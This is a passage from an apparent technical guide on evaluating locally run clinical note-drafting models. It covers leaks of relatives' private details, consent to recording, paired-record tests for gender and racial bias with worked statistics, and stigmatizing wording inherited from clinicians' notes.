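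Completeness, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, is the share of facts in an expert-edited reference note that also appear in the draft. If the reference note has 30 facts, the unedited draft contains about 20 of them and the edited draft about 17. The score gives a missing dose and a missing hobby equal weight, so clinicians need to see which facts are missing.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the second pass is a poor trade-off because it removes leaks from three more notes in every hundred than the simple instruction does, but lowers completeness by eight points. It is easier to justify for Mixtral 8×22B, where it cut leaks from 18% to 3% with a similar loss of completeness. The "Other" section reduces completeness less, but leaks rise sharply if the software fails to delete it. The doctor should also see that section before it is deleted, in case it contains something useful.

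### Newer models and other remedies

None of the six models is newer than 2024, but tests of newer models outside medicine give little reason to think the problem has gone away. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used 125 simulated office tasks, each with four facts the recipient needed and four the recipient should not see. GPT-5 disclosed at least one forbidden fact in 27.8% of tasks, compared with 21.3% for the older GPT-4o, though it also passed on more of the necessary facts (93.0% against 87.4%). Among models a hospital could run itself, Kimi-K2 leaked in 31.1% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1 leaked in only 15.8%, but it passed on barely half of what the recipient needed. GPT-5 has since been superseded, and office messages differ from clinical notes, so a hospital needs to test its own model on clinical notes.

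Extra training can reduce leaks of personal information. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, leaked about 26% of personal attributes at least once over 48 tasks, and under 5% after it was trained to judge when disclosure is appropriate.

Other training can make a model worse at protecting private details without anyone noticing. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on 3,000 examples of an office assistant that freely used any information it could reach. Accuracy on a test of appropriate disclosure fell by an average of 70%, but by less than 1.5% when the assistant in the examples asked permission first. Fine-tuning two of the models on ordinary customer-support conversations lowered accuracy by 17% to 19%, while scores on a standard safety test changed by at most 2%. None of these examples were clinical notes, but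 a hospital's old summaries contain details about relatives that doctors chose to record, and a model fine-tuned on them may learn to include such details. The hospital should therefore repeat its leak test after every round of fine-tuning.

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) proposes enforcing the rules in software outside the model, because even a well-trained model still makes the decision itself. *HEAMS* (2026) tested assistants that store facts about their users and found that those leaking fewer forbidden details also passed on fewer permitted ones. An assistant with every fact in its prompt leaked 51% of forbidden details and passed on 97% of permitted ones. A separate memory system leaked 35% and passed on 63%. Limiting that system to retrieving what each task needed lowered the figures to 17% and 57%. A hospital can likewise give the model only the documents a task needs, for example by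 leaving the social worker's notes on the family out of the prompt for a routine clinic letter.

### When a relative's details belong in the note

In the 420 transcripts, leaving the other person out was always correct, but notes from real consultations sometimes need details about other people. A parent's diabetes raises the patient's risk, a parent's psychiatric diagnosis may guide treatment, and a child's record may have to describe the carer's circumstances. A filter that removes everyone but the patient would delete these details.

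Often the note can include the instruction that follows from a private fact and leave out the fact itself. Engel's summary could ask the home-care agency to have a nurse check her warfarin doses, without explaining why her daughter should not do it alone. The reason can stay in the ward's own record. Deleting the daughter's name would not hide her identity if Engel has only one daughter.

A hospital should therefore test how often a model includes irrelevant facts about relatives and how often it omits relevant ones. Staff can add one fact of each kind to each of 100 invented records. Suppose one setup leaks nine irrelevant facts and keeps 95 relevant ones, while another leaks three and keeps 70. The second leaks six fewer facts but loses 25 more that a doctor needs. The first is probably the better choice, because a doctor can delete a line she sees more easily than she can notice a missing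 one.

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* leaves it to the clinician to decide which information about other people is unneeded and to remove it when reviewing the draft. Software can help by highlighting every sentence with a word such as "sister," "boss" or "neighbor."

### Another person's symptoms, or another patient's record

Sometimes the model attaches another person's details to the patient. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area in late 2024, and ten described stray material in their notes. In one case, a man mentioned that his wife's leg hurt too, and the scribe put her pain in his note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* warns that confusing the speakers can cause family history to be recorded as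 the patient's own, in a note that still reads naturally. Such errors breach the relative's privacy and could lead to the wrong treatment.

Text from an unrelated patient can come from a misfiled letter or, if the hospital has trained the model on identifiable notes, from the model's memorization of those notes. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) describes a scenario in which a doctor typing follow-up instructions accepts an automatic suggestion that puts another patient's name in the chart. Software can compare names, birth dates and patient numbers in the source documents and the draft with those of the current patient, and stop if they differ, but it would not catch details that appear without these identifiers, such as the wife's leg pain.

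### Relatives who read the record online

Many patients can read their notes through an online portal, and some share that access with a relative. NHS England's *Redacting information for online record access* tells family practices to hide entries that would seriously harm the patient or reveal confidential facts about someone else. Staff can hide only whole entries, so if a drafted note includes one sentence with another person's private details, they must either hide the entire consultation or show all of it.

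The guidance gives the example of a woman with early dementia who wants her husband to have access to her record but not to learn of an abortion in her student years. The practice hides the old entries, but clinicians can still see them, and so can a drafting system that has a clinician's access rights. If the model lists the abortion under past history in a new letter, the husband can read it there. The system should leave hidden entries out of the prompt unless the clinician adds them, and also hide any note that draws on them.

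Teenagers face a similar problem. US law gives patients and their legal representatives access to the record, but it also lets minors keep some kinds of care private, so hospitals offer parents and teenagers separate accounts. *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access* (Liang, Vedak and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that guardians open 64% to 76% of teenagers' accounts. That estimate comes from *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians*, which examined messages from 3,429 accounts at three institutions, so it may not hold for accounts that never send messages. Hiding a note only from the parent's account offers little protection if the parent also opens the teenager's.

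There is less evidence of actual harm. *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access* cites a US institution that received no confidentiality complaints from minors, and a Swedish survey in which 7% of young users said someone had opened their record without consent. But complaints are a weak measure, since a teenager may never learn that a parent has read a note.

Clinicians already protect patients by writing less. In *Open Notes in Swedish Psychiatric Care (Part 2)*, 22% of staff said they wrote less candidly once patients could read their records online. With an AI scribe, a remark about a violent partner may appear in the draft, and the doctor then has to delete it instead of just leaving it out. Deleting it can matter a great deal, because RCGP, the British family doctors' college, lists people in abusive situations among those most likely to face pressure to share access to their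 records.

### Consent to recording

Under NHS England's scribe guidance, clinicians can rely on implied consent to use a scribe for a patient's own care, but they must tell the patient at the start of the session and respect a refusal.

In the United States, patients have sued several health systems that use a scribe from the company Abridge. One suit alleges that Sharp HealthCare's records falsely stated that patients had agreed to be recorded (KPBS, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, 2025). An April 2026 suit accuses two other Californian providers of recording without consent (TechTarget, *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*). Another relies on Pennsylvania's wiretapping law (O'Brien, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, 2026). In Ohio, a suit accuses Dayton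 Children's Hospital of letting Abridge take recordings to improve its own products (Van Alstin, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, 2026).

These are allegations. Running the model locally and keeping the audio on the hospital's server would prevent the transfer alleged in Ohio, but it would not help a hospital that failed to ask for consent. The drafting system should also never add a sentence about consent unless the clinician has confirmed it.

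Asking patients for consent takes time, and one doctor in Huang and colleagues' study needed two to five minutes of a 10 to 15 minute visit to explain the scribe to a new patient. Seven of the study's 17 participants described patients who held back or wanted the scribe off when the subject was sensitive. In the pilot described in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, clinicians also asked everyone else in the room for consent. Clinicians can't ask someone who is mentioned but not present, such as a patient's brother who has HIV.

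NHS England allows hospitals to delete the recording and transcript once the clinician has approved the note. Until then, patients can request copies. A judge in Washington State ruled that patients there have no right to the audio, comparing it to handwritten notes (AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*). Early deletion protects the people a patient talked about, but it removes the best evidence if the patient later disputes the note.

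## Testing for bias with paired patient records

A doctor who reads one woman's draft note cannot tell whether the model would have written a different note about a man. A hospital can check this with a paired-record test, in which the model drafts notes from two versions of each record that differ in only one trait, such as sex, and the hospital compares the results across hundreds of patients. A locally run model suits this test well because the hospital can use real records without sending them anywhere.

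### What counts as bias in a note

Inclusion bias means that a model includes or omits different facts depending on the patient's group. For example, Mario's summary mentions trouble with stairs and Maria's does not, which would be inclusion bias if the same thing happened across many patients. Linguistic bias means that the model words the same facts differently, for instance by calling a man "disabled" but writing that a woman "has care needs."

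Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, looked for both kinds in summaries of care records from a London local authority. The study relies on counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. A system is counterfactually fair to a person if its output would be the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything else unchanged:

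P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a, X = x), for every output y and every other value a′

Here A is the trait, X is everything else in the record, and Ŷ(a) is the output when the trait has the value a. Let a be female and a′ male, and let y be a summary that mentions the stairs. If the model mentions them in 90% of the summaries it drafts for Maria and 95% of those for Mario, it violates the condition. The definition compares probabilities, so a difference between one pair of drafts does not prove a violation.

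Kusner and colleagues had simple outputs in mind, such as an insurance premium. Notes about Maria and Mario will always differ in their pronouns, so a hospital has to compare particular features of the text, such as which diagnoses appear. The swap also tests less than the definition covers. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing a description in a record shows only how the model reacts to those words. If Engel had lived as a man, much else in her record might differ too.

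Bias can cause representational harm, when a model describes one group less fairly than another, and allocational harm, when the description changes the care that people get. The London local authority provides care according to need, which staff judge partly from the written record. A care manager who reads that a man has a "complex medical history" and that a woman with the same illnesses lives in a town house may visit the man first. Rickman considers this likely but did not test how care managers react to the summaries, and an assessment in person would correct some of the false impressions.

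### Preparing the pairs

Staff should test with records from the hospital's own wards that resemble those the model will summarize. Invented records are useful for practicing the test. In *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026) published invented hospital records for 70 patients, with 20 to 50 notes each. Their software can also swap a patient's gender so that a hospital can compare the resulting discharge summaries, but they report no results from this comparison. Seventy patients are too few to detect anything but a large bias, and invented records contain biases of their own. GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy until the NHS England team started drawing allergies at random according to how common they are.

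#### Records that do not survive the swap

Some records stop making sense when the trait changes. Rickman removed texts about domestic violence and sex-specific body parts, including mentions of a past mastectomy. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, leaves out pregnancy and complaints involving the testicles, ovaries, prostate or cervix. Automatic swaps also need checking by hand. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added a patient's age, race and sex to the start of exam questions. The program used 45 when a question did not open with an age, so a case about a newborn could begin by describing a 45-year-old.

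Other records still make sense when the patient's sex is changed but should produce different notes. A hemoglobin level of 12.5 g/dL is below the usual limit for men and normal for women, so a summary that mentions anemia only for the male version may be correct. Graders in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* judged that 91% of answers to paired questions should not differ, so a difference may be right in the other 9%. A clinician should therefore mark the facts that may properly differ before anyone reads the drafts. Removing records that don't make sense for both sexes also limits the test, which then provides no evidence about obstetrics or breast surgery, where sex matters a great deal.

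#### Changing one trait and nothing else

To change a patient's sex, software has to replace the name, the title, every pronoun, and words such as "widow" in every document in the prompt. *EQUITRIAGE* swaps the name and gender together, then each one alone, which can show whether a model reacts to the name or to the stated gender. For other traits, *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a simpler method, which adds one phrase to a case, for example that the patient has no insurance or needs an interpreter, and leaves the symptoms and vital signs unchanged.

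Paired records that indicate race and sex by name need several names for each group. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found that the open-weight model Gemma 3 12B rated White men's pain slightly lower than every other group's when only a name indicated race and sex. The gap was 0.13 points on a 10-point scale when the White man was called Greg Baker, and 0.01 when he was called Todd Walsh. If the study had used only Greg Baker, the model's reaction to that name would have looked like bias against White men, although Young and Matthews did not formally test this explanation.

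Staff then have to confirm that nothing else changed. Software can list every word that differs between the two versions, and staff should reject any pair that differs in a word outside an approved list of names, titles, pronouns and similar words. The instructions in the prompt must match too. In a small pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues saw a model change its advice on controlled drugs in three of four cases when the patient was a Black woman on Medicaid or spoke little English. They discarded the result after noticing that they had reworded one prompt for the comparison patient when an earlier request failed.

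### Drafting and comparing the notes

The hospital should draft several notes from each version of a record, using the same settings it uses on the wards, and mix the two versions in random order. Ten drafts from each version of 600 records make 12,000 notes. At 22 seconds a note, the speed Naemi and Sahafi measured for Gemma 3 27B on a single processor, drafting them all would take about three days.

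The ten drafts from one version are not independent, so counting each as a separate case would make chance differences look significant. To avoid this, Young and Matthews average the differences within each case, then randomly reverse the direction of those averages thousands of times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the one they observed. A hospital can do the same with the share of drafts that mention a given fact.

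Comparing the facts is hard to automate, because a second model asked to report what is missing from each note may overlook omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error, and measured how often a model scored the flawed note lower. Chance would give a rate of 0.5. Eight designs achieved rates between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

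Listing the facts in the source first and then checking each one against the note helps to find omissions. With one version of this method, Fox and colleagues flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A version that does everything in one prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both methods missed most of the notes with omissions, so clinicians should also check a sample by hand. In a paired-record test, staff should use one list of facts for both versions of the patient record, because separate lists could differ even when the clinical facts are the same. About a third of the facts in Fox and colleagues' complete notes appeared in more than one place, so a fact counts as missing only if it appears nowhere in the note.

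To compare wording, software can count how often each word, or any word from a prepared list on a subject such as mental health, appears in notes about men and in notes about women. To compare tone, it can score each sentence as positive or negative, but the scoring software can itself be biased. Rickman tried three scoring programs on the swapped records before summarizing them, and dropped one because it gave different scores to texts that differed only in the person's gender. A hospital should apply the same check to any model it uses to compare facts.

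Comparing thousands of words produces some large differences by chance. The usual measure is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the trait had no effect. If a hospital treats every p-value below 0.05 as a sign of bias, about one in 20 tests of a fair model will be false positives. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction should limit false findings to an average of no more than about 5% of those accepted. Staff sort the p-values from smallest to largest, then compare the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with twice that amount, the third with three times that amount, and so on. They accept all results up to the last one that is within its limit.

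### Rickman's test on London care records

The records came from 3,046 older adults who received care from the London authority between 2010 and 2020. Rickman used the social workers' "pen portraits," short descriptions of a person's needs, and kept those of 200 to 500 words. Rickman removed duplicates and records in which the gender could not be swapped. Llama 3 then corrected the spelling and punctuation of each text and wrote a second version with the gender changed. Rickman discarded any pair whose versions differed in the number of sentences or, not counting words like "man" and "woman," in the number of words per sentence. That left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women.

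Four models summarized each version at six maximum lengths, from 50 tokens to no limit, which produced 29,616 summaries. Two were open-weight models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Google's Gemma with 7 billion. The other two, Meta's BART and Google's T5, dated from 2019 and served as a benchmark. The table gives the number of times words on each subject appeared in the 2024 models' summaries:

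| Subject of the words | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective descriptions, such as "rude" | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma's first three differences remained significant after correction, but none of Llama 3's did. No word appeared significantly more often for one gender in Llama 3's summaries. Gemma's summaries of men also scored as more negative on both tone measures, which fits with the greater attention to men's illnesses.

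Gemma's wording also differed between men and women. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times against 276, and "complex" 167 times against 105. "Despite" appeared more often for women (753 times against 478), often in sentences about how well a woman was managing despite her impairments. In one pair of summaries, the man had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications." Gemma also tended to begin women's summaries by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs," which explains why "text" appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 for men. In a short summary, this opening probably takes up space that could have held a diagnosis.

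A diagnosis that appears only in the man's summary may have been omitted from the woman's or invented in the man's. To find out which, Rickman searched every summary and its source text for 54 medical terms. Across all the summaries, only 18 terms had no basis in the source, 11 in women's summaries and seven in men's, so the differences came almost entirely from omissions.

The older models also showed bias, though with less consistent patterns. BART's summary for one woman added that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs," but its summary for the paired man did not. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rickman argues that even one such sentence could influence a care professional, so a hospital should read the pairs that differ most as well as compare the totals.

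Gemma's bias looks smaller on average than in the examples. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender. Men's summaries averaged about 4.07 physical health words and women's about 3.89, a difference of one word in every five or six summaries. "Disabled" appeared in at most one in 200 of the men's summaries. Most pairs probably differed little, but a few differed in ways that could affect someone's care.

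#### What the study leaves open

The texts had at most 500 words, partly because longer ones overloaded the graphics card. A discharge summary like Engel's draws on dozens of documents, so the model has to leave out far more and has more chances to choose differently for men and women. Rickman sees no strong reason to expect different results with longer texts, but the study did not test this.

Word counts also miss changes in emphasis or order, and they treat "no longer disabled" the same as "disabled." Gemma also used "able" more often for men (848 times, compared with 689 for women), so it seems to have written more directly about both what men could and could not do. The study covers only gender, and 69% of the people in it were White British. Rickman recommends similar tests for ethnicity and other legally protected characteristics.

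Another doubt is that Llama 3, the model that came out as unbiased, also prepared the texts. It had processed every record at least once, and the swapped version twice. Llama 3 may summarize text in its own style more consistently than text by social workers, which would make it look less biased than it is. The checks on sentences and word counts would catch an added phrase but not a word exchanged for a synonym. Rickman got similar results for both models on about 400 artificial notes, but those also came from language models. Rickman also cites research that found higher gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized Wikipedia text. A hospital can avoid the problem by swapping words with fixed rules or with a model that is not part of the test.

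Both companies have since released newer models, so a hospital shouldn't assume that today's Gemma is biased or that today's Llama is fair. Audits of newer models mostly test decisions, such as whether to admit a patient. They also found a complication that any test of notes must address.

### The noise floor

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so two drafts from the same record can differ. The amount of this variation is called the noise floor. Without measuring it, a hospital cannot tell whether Maria's and Mario's notes differ more than two of Maria's notes do.

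Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the noise floor by giving the same 16 invented cases to six models, ten times each for five models and six times for the other. The models made six yes-or-no decisions on each case, including whether to admit the patient. Depending on the model, two answers to the same case disagreed between 2.5% and 23.7% of the time. The two smallest models whose size is known, with about 4 billion parameters each, had the lowest and highest rates, so a hospital cannot estimate the noise floor from a model's size.

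The noise floor also depends on the type of decision. One model from Anthropic contradicted itself in 2.2% of comparisons about intensive care and 17.9% of those about caution with controlled drugs, a question for which the researchers had given it no criteria. A hospital should therefore measure the noise floor separately for each fact it checks. It will probably be lower for a diagnosis that the record states plainly than for a vague item such as "social situation."

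Much of the noise comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of 0, three of the four locally run models gave the same answers every time, and the fourth gave different answers in 2.7% of comparisons instead of 23.8%. The test should use the same temperature as the hospital's drafting system. If that system runs above 0, a test at 0 doesn't show how it behaves in use. Such a test can also exaggerate bias, because a small effect of the patient's sex can then decide a close choice the same way every time.

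#### Why the number of differences is a poor measure

A common measure of bias is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the output changes when the trait changes. Suppose, as before, that the model mentions the stairs in 90% of Maria's drafts and 95% of Mario's. Two drafts disagree if one mentions the stairs and the other does not. Two of Maria's drafts disagree in 18% of cases (2 × 0.90 × 0.10), and two of Mario's disagree in 9.5% (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). A draft for Maria and one for Mario disagree in 14% (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95).

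The flip rate of 14% is lower than Maria's noise floor, even though the model treats the two patients differently. Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general rule that the expected flip rate equals the average of the two noise floors plus the square of the difference in probability. Here that is 13.75% + 0.25% (0.05²) = 14%. Because the difference is squared, a small bias barely raises the flip rate, so a model can be biased even if its flip rate is no higher than the noise floor.

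The direction of the differences is much more informative. In the same example, the stairs are missing only from Maria's note in 9.5% of pairs and only from Mario's in 4.5%. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend the McNemar test, which compares these two counts. It works with one draft per version, so a hospital can start with single drafts and use repeated drafts to measure the noise floor. A test of direction can still miss bias that runs in opposite directions for different patients, for example if a model plays down heart disease in women and depression in men.

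Deb Purkayastha and colleagues report that six models changed 20.3% of their answers to exam questions when the prompt included a race and sex. Some of those answers would have changed anyway, and 20.3% is within the range of noise floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured for other models. We therefore cannot tell from the figure alone how much of the change is bias.

#### When settings matter more than the patient

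Young and Matthews compared how much a patient's identity, the choice of model and its settings affected the models' pain ratings and opioid treatment decisions. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 cases of people in pain. Each case appeared with eight identities, covering four races and both sexes, and the prompt either stated the identity or implied it through a name. The models produced 58,080 responses.

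None of the 1,386 comparisons between a White man and another patient remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant when the researchers corrected only within each model and setting, and in all six the model rated Black patients' pain higher or offered them opioids more often. In the 50 cases written by clinicians, pain ratings for the same case differed by at most 0.17 points out of 10. The opioid results were less precise, and in nine of 238 comparisons the researchers could not rule out a gap of 10 percentage points in how often a model offered the drug.

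The models differed far more from one another. When the prompt described the patient as a White man, Llama 3.2 3B chose the high opioid dose in 93% of responses, and a compressed version of Gemma 3 12B chose it in 6%. When an outside company ran Gemma 3 12B with 16 bits per parameter instead of 4, the figure rose to 31%, but the pain ratings barely changed. The software and prompt format also differed, so the number of bits may not explain the increase. Whatever the cause, a hospital that compresses a model to fit its server needs to run the bias test on the compressed version.

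In a pilot for the same audit, two of the four models copied the patient's own pain score every time the cases included it, so their answers could not show bias. A drafting model probably does the same with facts that the record states briefly and clearly. The test records should therefore contain more information than fits in the note, so that the model has to select what to include.

### Tests of notes and tests of decisions

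The pain audit found no clear bias in short, structured answers, but a model that recommends the same drug to Maria and Mario could still leave a diagnosis out of Maria's summary. Young and Matthews acknowledge that their short answer format may have concealed bias that would appear in longer text. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* seems close to a test of note writing because it used 50 real hospital notes with the patient's gender swapped, but it asked GPT-4o for possible diagnoses rather than a note.

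| Source | What the model produced | Type of output |
|---|---|---|
| Rickman | Summaries of care records | Notes |
| Poulett and colleagues | Discharge summaries, with no bias results so far | Notes |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Admission, intensive care, opioids and three other choices | Decisions |
| Young and Matthews | Pain ratings and opioid doses | Decisions |
| *EQUITRIAGE* | Urgency of emergency patients | Decisions |
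| *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* | Urgency of emergency patients | Decisions |
| *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* | Possible diagnoses | Decisions |
| Deb Purkayastha and colleagues | Exam answers with explanations | Answers |
| *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* | Answers to questions about care | Answers |

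Of these, only Rickman's study has measured bias in drafted notes, and it used models from 2024. A hospital with a newer model will have to produce most of the evidence itself.

### A worked example

Suppose Engel's hospital prepares 600 pairs of records and checks the drafted summaries for 20 diagnoses. Heart failure is missing only from the woman's summary in 48 pairs and only from the man's in 27. In the other 525 pairs, both summaries mention it or both leave it out. The hospital then drafts each woman's summary a second time, without changing anything, and compares the two drafts.

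| | Woman's version and man's version | Woman's version drafted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing only from the first note | 48 | 36 |
| Missing only from the second note | 27 | 34 |
| Pairs that disagree | 75 (12.5%) | 70 (11.7%) |
| McNemar's statistic | 5.88 | 0.06 |
| p-value | about 0.015 | about 0.81 |

Anyone who looked only at the flip rate would see 12.5% against a noise floor of 11.7% and might conclude that the model is fair. The McNemar test uses only the pairs that disagree. If sex made no difference, each of the 75 would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss, so the hospital would expect about 37 or 38 on each side. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

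(48 − 27)² ÷ (48 + 27) = 441 ÷ 75 = 5.88

A fair model would produce a value this high about 1.5% of the time. For the repeated drafts, the calculation is (36 − 34)² ÷ 70 = 0.06, a value consistent with chance. The hospital should also draft the man's version twice, since the amount of random variation between drafts can differ between the two versions.

The heart failure result, with a p-value of 0.015, would be significant if the hospital had tested only that diagnosis, but it tested 20. In 20 independent tests of a fair model, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.015 or lower is about one in four. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction requires the smallest of 20 p-values to be at most 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, unless several other diagnoses also have low p-values. The heart failure result is not significant after this correction.

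The model may still be biased. If the difference is real, 21 more women than men in every 600 lose the diagnosis, or about one woman in 29. To find out, the hospital needs a larger sample. If it repeats all 20 tests, it needs about 1,500 pairs for an 80% chance of confirming a difference of this size. If it names heart failure in advance as the only diagnosis it will test, about 800 pairs would give the same chance, but they have to be new records, because the first 600 are the reason it picked heart failure. Both figures are probably too low, since the most striking of 20 results is likely to overstate the true difference.

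The calculation also depends on reliable counting. Software can search for a named diagnosis and its synonyms and abbreviations, and staff can read the notes where it finds nothing. If the hospital relied on a model that spots 37% of omissions, the rate for Fox and colleagues' single prompt, it would find about 18 and 10 instead of 48 and 27. The p-value would then be about 0.13, even without accounting for false alarms, and the hospital would probably stop investigating.

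While staff collect the new records, a clinician should read the 75 pairs that disagree. If many of the women's notes mention "heart problems" where the men's mention heart failure, the model has replaced a diagnosis with a vaguer phrase, much as Gemma did with delirium and Covid-19. If the women's notes don't mention the heart, the family doctor may not learn of the condition from the summary. The clinician should also check whether anything in the records might justify the difference. A paired-record test cannot reveal bias already in the source record, because both versions contain it.

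## Finding inherited wording and uneven error rates

Suppose a hospital doctor writes that Maria Engel "insists" she never misses a warfarin tablet, and a nurse calls her "non-compliant" because she missed a blood test at a clinic she had no way of reaching. A model that copies both remarks into the discharge summary has made no error, because they are in the source, and the paired-record test cannot detect them. That test also can't show whether a model makes more mistakes about some patients than others, because changing a name does not change how a patient speaks, how long her record is or how rare her illness is. To find either problem, a hospital has to examine notes about its real patients.

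### Slanted wording in clinicians' notes

Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, searched about 13 million notes from a large US health system for words that cast doubt on a patient's honesty, such as "claims" and "insists," or ability to give a reliable account, such as "poor historian." Such wording appeared in about 1.1% of notes about Black patients (45,536) and 0.7% of notes about White patients (53,616). After adjustment for insurance, addiction, severe mental illness, department and other factors, the odds were still 29% higher for Black patients. The odds of a supportive phrase such as "good historian" were 18% lower for Black patients. Notes about Asian patients showed the opposite pattern.

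Contrary to the trend, "drug seeking" and similar terms were less common in notes about Black patients than in notes about others. It is also impossible to tell from the notes how often a clinician's doubt was justified, though that rate would have to differ by race to explain the gap.

*Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, which covers US care for people with few other options, reports stigmatizing terms in only 0.6% of 15 million notes. However, 3.1% of all patients had at least one such note, as did 15.9% of those who had been homeless. The share of patients matters more than the share of notes for a discharge summary, because the model draws on many of a patient's notes at once. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues, 2025) covers 18,646 women admitted to give birth and reports 22% higher odds of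 stigmatizing language for Black patients than for White patients.

Copying spreads stigmatizing wording further. In *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025) cite research in which clinicians entered only 18% of inpatient progress notes by hand and imported or copied most of the rest. They also review research on how such wording affects readers. Clinicians who read "substance abuser" were more likely to blame the patient than those who read "person with substance use disorder." Physicians who read notes with stigmatizing wording formed more negative attitudes and treated pain less aggressively. In a survey of 655 emergency physicians, those who called patients with sickle cell disease "sicklers" followed treatment guidelines less closely, but the word may only reflect an attitude they already held.

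### How slanted notes affect models

Models react to this wording as well. For *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues wrote an invented case for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then made slanted versions with up to 21 changes, seven of each kind:

| Kind of wording | Slanted version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | "still has 10/10 pain" |
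| Blame | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" |
| Maligning | "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | "has about 8–10 pain crises per year" |

Each condition had one neutral and 14 slanted versions, and the researchers combined each version with 128 patient profiles that varied in name, age, gender and other traits. That made 1,920 questions per model and condition, or 69,120 in all. The nine models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and open-weight models such as Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen-3.5. Each model chose among four treatments, scored 0 for the most limited, 50 for the two in the middle and 100 for the most thorough. For sickle cell pain, the options ranged from ketorolac, a non-opioid, to a high dose of the opioid hydromorphone.

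All nine models tended toward less thorough care when the case contained slanted wording. A single slanted sentence shifted decisions significantly, and more sentences shifted them further. Wording that expressed doubt lowered the treatment scores most. Qwen and DeepSeek were the most affected, and GLM-5.0, also open-weight, was the least. The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's race, gender or age, so a model can pass a paired-record test and still recommend different care because of a colleague's remark.

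Huang, Zhou and colleagues intended to change only the tone, but "frequently overuses" and "sometimes requires more" describe different amounts of drug use, and a careful doctor might respond to that difference. The most thorough option is also not always the best. For knee pain, it was an MRI scan and a referral to a surgeon, which many patients with arthritis don't need. The single-sentence result is harder to dismiss because the facts changed very little. The study tested decisions, so it doesn't show whether a model that reads slanted notes also leaves more out of a summary.

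### What detectors catch and what they confuse

The simplest way to detect stigmatizing language is with a word list. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, used a list of 251 terms to compare drafts from two commercial scribes with the versions that clinicians at a Californian health system signed. Of 66,297 note sections, 21.4% contained a listed term in the draft and 24.0% contained one in the signed version.

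Those percentages are poor estimates of slanted writing. "Control" made up more than a third of the matches in the drafts, and "failure" was also common, but both often appear in phrases like "blood pressure control" and "heart failure." The list also includes "non-alcoholic," part of the name of a liver disease. The clinicians' edits are more informative. They added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times, and they added "poor historian" 11 times, so a hospital can't count on their review to remove slanted wording.

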